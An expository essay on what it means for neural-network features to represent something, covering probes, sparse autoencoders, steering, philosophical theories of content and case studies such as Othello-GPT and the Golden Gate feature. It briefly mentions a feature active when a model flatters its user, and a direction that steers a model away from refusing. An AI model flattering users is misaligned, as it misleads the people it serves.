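# What makes a neural network feature represent something, and how to test for structured content

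## What does it mean to say that a feature represents something?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Many of its explanations appeal to representations. According to these explanations, an image classifier recognises a dog partly because something inside it stands for floppy ears, and a language model can answer a question about San Francisco using something inside it that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. These internal items are usually called features. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure but do not put features in by hand, so researchers look for them afterwards in a very large collection of numbers.

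In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activity inside a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) adopts the stricter sense used by philosophers, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. The claim "this represents the Golden Gate Bridge" could be false only in the strict sense, because any activity counts as a representation in the loose sense.

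### Activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. For any one input, a layer of d neurons produces d activations, which form an activation vector, a point in a d-dimensional activation space. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of that space. Most directions don't line up with an axis, so moving along one changes many neurons' activations slightly. The inner product of an activation vector and a direction measures how strongly the vector points along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

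Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and the sequence of these vectors is the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

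h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vectors plus everything the layers so far have added. A late layer can therefore use a direction that an early layer added.

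### The linear representation hypothesis

The simplest arrangement would give each property its own neuron. Some neurons do come close, but many respond strongly to several properties that seem to have nothing to do with each other. Researchers describe such neurons as polysemantic, and their discovery moved the search from neurons to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that directions are the right place to look. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give it this form, for an input text x and m properties that the text may have:

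h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_m(x)a_m.

Here h(x) is the activation vector, z₁(x) is the degree to which the text has property 1 (such as being about cats or being cheerful), and a₁ is a fixed vector for that property. We can expect the equation to hold only roughly in real networks. A cheerful text about a cat would produce approximately the cat vector plus the cheerfulness vector, plus the vectors for the text's other properties.

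Garg and colleagues distinguish this from a second claim, which earlier work often conflated with it, that one can read each value back out by taking the inner product of h(x) with some vector b. The b for a property need not equal its a. If the cat vector and the cheerfulness vector are 60 degrees apart, cheerfulness affects the inner product of h(x) with the cat vector. Using a different b, perpendicular to the cheerfulness vector, removes that effect. The direction along which a network writes a property can therefore differ from the best direction for reading it, and "the cat direction" could mean either.

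How far the hypothesis holds is an empirical question. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent findings of interpretable features that have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

A layer has far fewer neurons than there are things worth representing. In *superposition*, a proposed solution, the network encodes more features than the layer has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features with vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the inner products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero identifies it correctly. When the first two are present, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold still identifies the right features, but their strengths are wrong. When all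 three are present, the vectors cancel and every inner product is zero. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active together, a number of neurons on the order of k² log m is enough to store all m features and read them out linearly. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof shows that such codes are possible, but doesn't establish whether trained networks use them.

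A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use grammatical number as an example. A researcher runs a language model on many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, records the activations at some layer, trains the probe to separate the two groups, and then tests it on new sentences. In the simplest case the probe is a single vector b with a threshold, which ties probing directly to the linear hypothesis. The researcher must choose the property in advance and know the correct label for each training sentence.

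A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no such list of properties. It is a second network that learns to reproduce an activation vector through a much wider middle layer, in which almost all units must stay at zero. Each unit of that layer has a direction in the original activation space, so the trained SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the best-known application, described in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million units on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit was most active on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. Researchers name such units by looking at which inputs activate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that other dictionaries would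 also fit the activations.

*Steering* instead tests how a direction affects the output. While the model runs, a researcher adds a multiple of some vector to the residual stream, replacing h with h + αa, and observes how the output text changes. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate direction, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge, whatever the question. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the method's underlying assumption that meaningful concepts lie along linear directions, which researchers can therefore both probe and manipulate.

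### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant an internal component, but much of the literature also uses the word for what the component responds to. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples of both uses from two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", which are parts of the network, but also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for what a network responds to, such as the colour red or a dog snout, though they also considered defining features as directions in activation space.

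Papers still define "feature" in different ways. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text and add that features can exist independently of any language model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define one as a subspace of a network's representation space, which cannot exist without the network. "This text has the feature" makes sense only on the first definition.

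Williams resolves the tension with a distinction that philosophers of cognitive science have long applied to brains. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activations. Its *content* is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are their content. In Williams's essay, a content is an object, property, category or relation. A year later, Williams and colleagues add propositions to the list. Strictly speaking, "feature" refers to the vehicle, so when a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge is its content.

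In the term z₁(x)a₁, the vector a₁ belongs to the network, while z₁(x) describes the text. Taken literally, the formula means that the vector is present exactly to the degree that the text has the property, so the network could never be wrong. But according to Chalmers, other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate feature. If the feature's content is the Golden Gate Bridge, this is misrepresentation, because the vehicle is active with its usual content when that content is false. If its content is wider, such as famous bridges, the same activity may be correct. To describe such cases, a definition must separate how strongly the direction is active from whether the thing is really there.

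### What a content rests on, and how anyone could tell

Someone who says that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge is claiming that the direction is a vehicle (the thing that does the representing) and that the bridge is its content (the thing represented). They usually also make an unstated assumption about what connects the two.

The claim about vehicles is that the representation is this direction, rather than a single neuron or a pattern spread over several layers. This claim can be false even when experiments on the direction succeed. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. That finding doesn't rule out that other structures in the network also represent refusal.

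The claim about content is that the direction stands for the Golden Gate Bridge rather than bridges in general, San Francisco, or the words "Golden Gate". These tend to appear together in text, so an experiment has to separate them before it can provide evidence for one over the others.

The facts that give the direction this content and no other are what *ground* the content, connecting it to the vehicle. Chalmers gives the example of a neuron in the visual system. Saying that the neuron represents edges describes its content, while saying that it does so because of causal connections between the neuron and edges explains what grounds that content. Two researchers might agree that the direction represents the bridge but disagree about why, one because text about the bridge activates it and the other because of its effect on the model's output. Philosophical theories of content also disagree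 about this, and some look instead to training history or to a vehicle's relations with other vehicles.

Grounds also differ from evidence. A positive laboratory test is evidence of an infection, but the infection itself is the virus multiplying in the body, whether or not anyone tests for it. Similarly, a probe can provide evidence of what a network represents, but the researcher builds it outside the network, and deleting it doesn't change what the network represents. On some theories, the correlation that the probe detects is part of what grounds the content, while on others it is only a sign of that content.

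The difference matters in practice because a claim about content can be wrong even when the evidence is good. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, we can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents refusal, since some other property that influences both the activations and the refusals could produce the same result. For instance, a probe could predict refusals very well from a layer that registered only how harmful a request is. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we also learn that they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they are *the* mechanism of refusal. Millière and Buckner add that even a successful probe and a successful intervention together do not show that a state can be correct or incorrect about anything. Showing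 that requires a theory of what the state is supposed to indicate.

Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of that concept. This is a sensible working definition, and they present it as an operational one. But because the tests are part of the definition, anyone who adopts it has stipulated that prediction and causal influence suffice for the association, and cannot then cite the same two results as independent support for a claim about content in the strict sense.

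### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes *concepts*, such as those of the Golden Gate Bridge or of a cat, from *propositions*, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Of the two, only propositions can be true or false, and on one standard view they are composed of concepts. Most of the labels that researchers attach to SAE features name concepts at best, and some do not do even that. For example, Chalmers mentions a feature labeled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A system can flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the feature may correspond to a disposition of the model rather than to anything the model represents.

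Chalmers shows why a list of concepts is not enough with the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and the list doesn't determine which. Adding *not* to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because "Kill the humans, not the robots" and "kill the robots, not the humans" draw on the same concepts. A plain sum of one fixed vector per concept is also the same for both, because addition ignores order. The network therefore needs some way to mark which concept goes with which position, and how it does this is known as the binding problem. A network also couldn't have a separate feature for every proposition, since a thousand names and two hundred countries already allow 200,000 propositions about who lives where. Chalmers accepts that a few SAE features may stand for whole propositions,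 such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but rules out that every proposition has its own feature.

A system can hold the same proposition in different ways, called *attitudes*. Williams and colleagues contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to bring it about, which would lead to nearly opposite behaviour. A system might also suppose that the house is on fire to work out what would follow, or give it a probability of one in ten. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may find something belief-like, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals. A researcher would need independent information about what the system's goals are.

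Some attitudes are active at a given moment, while others are dormant, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places the active ones in a network's activations and the dormant ones in its weights. On this view, methods that read activations would detect only the active attitudes.

People dispute whether a neural network can believe or want anything, partly because they usually take beliefs and desires to be states of a mind. Chalmers avoids the dispute by speaking of generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that the temperature be 70.

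## Is carrying information, and being used, enough for representing?

One account of what gives a representation its content starts from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature, whether or not anyone interprets them. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea into a theory of knowledge and meaning in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). The idea suits neural networks because researchers can estimate how much information a layer carries about any property they have labels for.

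### Information and probes

The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information* quotes Dretske's definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and the background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Suppose a wildlife camera's network contains a unit that fires at every cat and every fox at dusk, but at nothing else. Of 1,000 pictures, 200 show a cat, 40 show a fox at dusk and 760 show neither. The probability of a cat is 0.2 before anyone checks the unit, and 200/240, or about 0.83, once the unit has fired. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the unit does not carry the information that there is a cat. It does carry the information that there is a cat or a fox at dusk, because the probability of that rises from 0.24 to 1.

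Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected to Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1, though he did not think the mistake fatal to Dretske's plan. Few states of a trained network would meet that requirement. But with a lower threshold, such as 0.9, a state could carry the information that the animal is a cat and the information that it is asleep, each with probability 0.9, without carrying the information that it is both (the probability is 0.81 if the two are independent).

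Mutual information avoids the threshold. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here Z is the property, h is the activation, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. In the example, knowing whether the unit fired reduces the uncertainty about whether there is a cat from 0.722 bits to 0.156 bits on average, so the unit carries 0.566 bits of information about cats.

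Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that informational theories explain why probes are relevant to representation. If a probe can predict from the activations alone whether a cat is present, the activations must carry information about cats. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the connection exact. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct label. The expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits on the camera's unit would establish that the unit carries at least 0.422 bits about cats. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a better probe might succeed.

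### The disjunction problem

The camera's unit also carries 0.795 bits about whether the picture shows a cat or a fox at dusk, which is all the uncertainty about that question. If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, the unit represents cat-or-fox-at-dusk and is right every time it fires. The disjunction problem is that a theory that identifies a state's content with whatever reliably activates it leaves no room for misrepresentation, because any apparent mistake can be counted as correct by adding another "or" to the content.

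Requiring only a weaker connection doesn't help. If it were enough for firing to make something more probable, the unit would represent foxes at dusk as well as cats, because firing raises the probability of a fox at dusk from 0.04 to 0.17. It would also represent fur and whiskers.

Dretske's solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, is that a state represents that p if it carried the information that p at the end of a learning period. A fox that appears later can then activate the state wrongly. In the example, this works only if the training pictures included no foxes at dusk, and even then the unit would have fired if one had been included. Other theories appeal instead to what training selected a state for.

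Jerry Fodor's causal theory replaces information with a lawlike connection between properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* explain. It faced the same difficulty, since a blow to the head can cause a thought of a dog, just as a dog can. Fodor's answer was asymmetric dependency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. Roughly, the unit means *cat* if foxes activate it only because cats do, so that breaking the link between cats and the unit would also break the fox link, while breaking the fox link would leave the cat link intact. But a unit in a real network may well respond to pointed ears and reflecting eyes. In that case neither link depends on the other, and the ears and eyes look like a better candidate for the content than either animal.

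The encyclopedia's notes also caution against treating the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as the same problem. A theory could count it as an error when dust on the lens activates the unit, yet leave open whether the unit means just *cat* or the broader *cat or fox at dusk*.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when other bridges activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Someone who always widens the label will fit the activations better but will never find an error.

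### Why decodability is too cheap

Carrying information is also a very weak requirement. A layer that preserves the whole input carries information about every property that the input determines. If the text contains a long number, the layer carries information about whether that number is prime, and a powerful enough probe could work this out even if the model never does. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes a similar point about a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though nobody would say that the map represents the ink.

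Researchers can reduce this risk with a *control task*, a method that Harding credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). They reassign the labels at random and check whether the same kind of probe can still learn them. If it can, it is able to memorise, so its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Even if a probe passes this check, its success shows only that a simple probe could extract the property, which the network itself may never do.

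An obvious remedy is to add a condition about use, so that a state's content depends partly on what it does downstream. Goldstein and Levinstein note that in 1975 Fodor required genuine representations to have causal powers. But a state can carry information about one property and affect the output because of another property it also encodes. The state's information about the property in question must itself affect the output.

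### Harding's three criteria

Harding combines information and use with a third condition, the possibility of error. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. She also assumes a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The vehicle is the pattern of activations across all these inputs, because a single vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it.

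The *information* criterion requires the pattern of activations to carry information about the property. Researchers test this by checking whether a probe trained on the activations can predict the property for inputs it has not seen.

The *use* criterion requires the system to use that information to perform the task. To test this, researchers need to remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. Since nobody knows how the downstream part of the system extracts the information, Harding uses probes as stand-ins. She suggests counting only plausible stand-ins, for instance linear probes no larger than necessary. Her *ablate* intervention must make the predictions of every successful probe of this kind less certain, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged, a requirement she calls the control condition.

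The output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two verbs should get about 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that the model uses number, even if it made predictions worse. Harding adds that if performance drops on inputs where number is irrelevant, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

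The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that an activation could in principle be wrong about the property. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, researchers apply a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label, *noun*, and again leaves other properties alone. If the activation did misrepresent the word, the model should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. A layer with no information about parts of speech wouldn't misrepresent them, so this test distinguishes error from a lack of information.

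The result of the *correct* test on the camera depends on the task. Switching the unit off for a picture of a fox at dusk improves the output if the task is to label cats, but worsens it if the task is to warn the owner of a henhouse. The task therefore determines whether the unit counts as representing *cat* or *cat or fox at dusk*, and Harding stipulates the task. She acknowledges this, and describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. She also allows that if two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change only one, it may be indeterminate which of them the network represents.

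Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria as conditions for activations to count as representations. Researchers who adopt these criteria need demanding tests, which existing methods only approximate.

### Removing a property by projection

*Iterative null space projection* is one way to approximate the *ablate* intervention. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, then project each activation vector onto the probe's null space (the directions that don't affect its output). They repeat this with new probes, each trained on what remains, until a new probe can no longer detect the property. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered vectors and check whether its output gets worse.

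Suppose an activation vector is (3, 1) and a probe for part of speech reads along the direction (1, 0). Projecting out that direction to remove part of speech leaves (0, 1). If a probe for tense reads along (0.6, 0.8), its reading falls from 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 to 0.8, so the projection has changed tense as well. If the model's output then gets worse, the model may have been using either property.

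Harding argues that the method does not guarantee the control condition. Removing one direction leaves another intact only if the two are perpendicular, and under superposition many are not. The method therefore cannot, by itself, separate the hypothesised content from a confounded one. Further experiments could. Researchers can check probes for tense before and after the projection. Harding also suggests an alternative intervention that adjusts the activation step by step to change the prediction for one property, with a penalty for changing the predictions for others. Both approaches require researchers to have already thought of tense as a rival explanation.

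A common safeguard is to compare the result with a random projection that removes the same number of dimensions, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2020. This controls for the damage any projection would do, but not for damage to one particular rival. Projection can also leave some of the information in place, because it removes only what linear probes can read. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property afterwards.

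Interchange interventions replace an activation with one computed on a different input. Another weakness of using them to test content is that we must assume the network represented that other input correctly.

### Yetman's objections

Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to exploit the information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. This account is close to Harding's, but it leaves out the task and the misrepresentation criterion.

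He objects that tying representation to a task makes representations explain too little. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two places in the city. If having a representation were always relative to one task, we would lose that general explanation.

This is a fair complaint, but Yetman's own account also depends on tasks. He discusses a finding that BERT used a shortcut to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepting any conclusion made up of words from the premise. The shortcut works on some datasets and fails on others, so he concedes that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment. A defender of Harding can recover much of the generality by testing the same state on many tasks and claiming no more than the results support.

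He objects to the misrepresentation criterion because correct representation and success don't always go together. Someone with an accurate map but a reversed compass will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well on the highways. He concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, and that the criterion is unnecessary. He adds that knowledge is a kind of representation that cannot be false.

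These examples count more against Harding's test than against her criterion. If the compass is reversed, correcting an error on the map might not improve the driving, so the *correct* intervention could miss a real misrepresentation. But the criterion only requires that error be possible, and the highway map is wrong about the side streets even if its owner never visits them. Harding says that misrepresentation typically, but not always, harms performance. The case of knowledge isn't decisive either, because the same internal state would have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

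The criterion also helps settle what a unit represents, which Yetman's conditions leave open. The camera's unit can satisfy all four conditions both for *cat* and for *cat or fox at dusk*, and Yetman says explicitly that he is not explaining what determines content. To choose between these two contents, we have to say when the unit would be wrong.

### Standards for belief-like states

The problem of rival contents is even harder for beliefs, because the property to decode is truth itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

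Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth. The test statements have to be uncontroversial, and for such statements, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of their statements contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy fell even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences, so they had not learned to detect truth.

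Coherence means that the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic and probability, and don't change when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test for it without knowing which beliefs are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system will not believe both that it is and that it isn't. But many things other than belief are also coherent, such as what is true in a fictional world.

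Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found some evidence against it, since the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently in every domain, but then we couldn't read its beliefs on questions where we don't already know the answer.

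Use means that the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to choose its output. In their example, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and wants to stay dry. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. Use is generally harder to test for beliefs than for grammatical number, because a belief's effect on the output depends on the system's goals. For example, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, but the two will say different things.

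Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant here, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. Their standards work better together than separately, but they don't rule out every rival. For example, a state that tracks what scientists accept could be accurate, fairly coherent, uniform across many subjects, and very useful to a model that predicts text.

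### The Othello model

Othello is a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on millions of games written only as lists of moves, an experiment Yetman describes in detail. They gave the model no rules and no picture of a board, but at its best it proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, they retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

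They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the error rate was only 1.7%, which satisfies the information criterion. But the successful probes were nonlinear, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that such a probe could succeed even if the model did not represent the board. If it were powerful enough, it could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and compute the board itself.

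Later work made that explanation much less plausible. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" rather than the two colours. This makes sense because whether a disc is black depends on both whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is and which colour that player has, and a linear probe cannot combine two facts in this way. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) also found a linear code for the board.

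Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They added a vector to the residual stream at each layer to flip a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This comes close to deliberately induced misrepresentation, because the edited activations encoded a different board from the one the moves had produced. Harding's third test would do the reverse, starting from the model's rare illegal moves and checking whether correcting a wrongly encoded square makes the move legal.

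The use criterion doesn't hold equally throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues found that as a game progresses, the model often computes its move before it has computed the board state. Yetman's explanation is that late in the game almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model doesn't need the board state.

Some rival accounts of what the feature represents remain open. "Mine" and "black" are hard to separate in a single position, because an edit that changes the owner of a disc also changes its colour. If the same vector has the expected effect on both players' turns, that favours "mine". A deeper ambiguity is whether the feature represents the state of the board or a fact about the text, namely that the moves listed so far, under the rules, leave this square with the current player. The moves fix the board completely, so the two contents agree for every possible game, and neither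 probes nor edits to the activations can separate them. Someone who prefers the board needs another reason, such as that it gives a simpler explanation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is weaker, even though its effects are more striking. The feature is active on text and pictures of the bridge, which satisfies the information criterion. As evidence of use, Yetman reports that when Templeton and colleagues fixed the activation at ten times its original value, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for brain sciences changed the model's answer about which science is most interesting from physics to neuroscience. Yetman thinks these features appear to meet all four of his conditions.

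By Harding's standards, the experiment shows that the direction has an effect related to the bridge, but not yet that the model normally uses information about the bridge. She warns that activations far outside their usual range can produce strange behaviour. A more informative test would be to remove the feature while the model processes ordinary text about the bridge, provided that the results of probes for San Francisco, suspension bridges and tourist attractions stayed roughly the same.

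The feature could therefore still represent famous bridges or San Francisco. It could also be more a disposition to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge than a representation of it, which would explain the steering results equally well. Its activity on pictures is evidence against the narrowest alternative, that it represents the words "Golden Gate", but not against the others.

A feature's error would have to concern a proposition, such as that the current passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could then look for passages about another bridge that activate the feature and lead the model to make a mistake, such as placing that bridge in San Francisco. If lowering the feature's activation corrected the mistake and left the rest of the answer intact, we would have a reason to call the original activation a misrepresentation rather than widen the feature's label to "famous bridges".

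Later research also gives some reason for caution about the method. Yetman cites Wu and colleagues (2025) for evidence that probes detect representations more reliably than dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders. The bridge feature could still be a good one, but its label needs testing against these rivals.

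## Does training history decide what a feature represents?

Harding defines error relative to a stipulated task, while teleosemantic theories define it relative to history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well without making noise. On these theories, an internal state's content likewise depends on what the state did that explains why selection kept it, and misrepresentation is a failure to do that.

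### The toad and the fly

Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their habitat are usually insects such as flies. Philosophers disagree about what the cells that trigger the snap represent.

On Karen Neander's account, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being reliably produced by. The toad's cells represent small, dark, moving objects because they fire in response to them and toads with such cells were better at hunting flies. Ruth Millikan (1984) focuses instead on the mechanisms that use the state, which she calls its consumers. On her account, the state represents the condition that must hold for the consumers to do their job in the way that explains their survival. The toad's consumers are the mechanisms for snapping and digesting, and a snap feeds the toad only if it catches something edible, so the cells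 represent food, or perhaps flies.

The two versions differ on what counts as an error. If the toad snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, Millikan's version implies that the cells misrepresented the pellet as food. On Neander's version, the cells correctly represented the pellet as small, dark and moving, even though the toad got no food. They would be wrong only if they fired at something without those features, such as a large pale stone after a brain injury.

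Both versions answer the disjunction problem by restricting a state's content to the cases that help explain why the state survived. Lead pellets never fed an ancestral toad, so on Millikan's version the content is not "food or pellet", however reliably pellets trigger the cells.

But both proposals leave some indeterminacy. Every fly that fed a toad was also an insect and a source of protein, so "toads survived because they caught flies" describes the same meals as "toads survived because they caught protein". Millikan's appeal to consumers rules out "small dark thing", but it doesn't obviously settle whether the content is "fly", "insect" or "protein". Neander rules out "fly" by appealing to causes, but she then has to explain why the content isn't the pattern of light on the toad's retina, which also caused the cells to fire every time.

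In the wildlife camera example, the unit fires at cats and at foxes at dusk. Suppose the network has a single connection of strength w from this unit to its output, and gives "cat" a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) whenever the unit fires. Under a standard training loss, each picture of a cat pushes w up in proportion to 1 − p, and each picture of a fox, labelled "no cat", pushes it down in proportion to p. If w starts at 0, then p is 0.5, so the 200 cats push w up by 100 units and the 40 foxes push it down by 20. The connection grows until the two pushes balance, at p = 200/240, or about 0.83. The connection exists because of the cats, since the foxes only weakened it. The unit's function therefore concerns cats, even though the unit carries more information about whether a cat or a fox at dusk is present.

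However, pointed ears and reflecting eyes were also present for every upward push. If they make the unit fire, Neander's version gives it the content *pointed ears and reflecting eyes*, so firing at a fox is correct. Millikan's version favours *cat*, because the output is right only if there is a cat. Interpretability researchers who appeal to training history still have to choose between the two versions.

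### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

This use of the camera assumes that training can do the work of natural selection. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a computer calculates how the loss L (a measure of the network's errors) would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training by gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection to give weight configurations functions. Configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do, so a configuration's function is its role in reducing that error. They acknowledge that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces error. They consider this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics because both are optimisation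 processes that provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

They seem right about directedness. A thing's function explains why it is there, and "the connection is strong because strengthening it reduced errors about cats" gives that kind of explanation even if weaker connections were not first tried at random. Another difference is that natural selection compares organisms in a population, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. The derivative does compare the current weight with slightly different values, but no network ever had those values, so someone who thinks selection requires actual competitors will not accept this comparison as a substitute.

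That objection matters less if learning can give states functions without selection. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) attributes this view to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory of content allows learning alone to supply the relevant history. A person who learns to recognise a new bird acquires a state with a function, even though selection did not eliminate people with rival states.

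Gradient descent changes a network's weights, but a feature is a direction in the activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. A feature can therefore have a function only through the weights that produce and use it. Some features may be by-products, like the sound a heart makes. According to teleosemantics, a direction that correlates with a property but never helped reduce the loss has no content, even if a probe can accurately decode the property from it.

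### The vector grounding problem

Even if training is selection, a language model's states might have only the function of tracking text, because training rewards the model for predicting text. Stevan Harnad raised a related worry in 1990 with the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the problem to vectors, asking whether a model's internal states can be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them.

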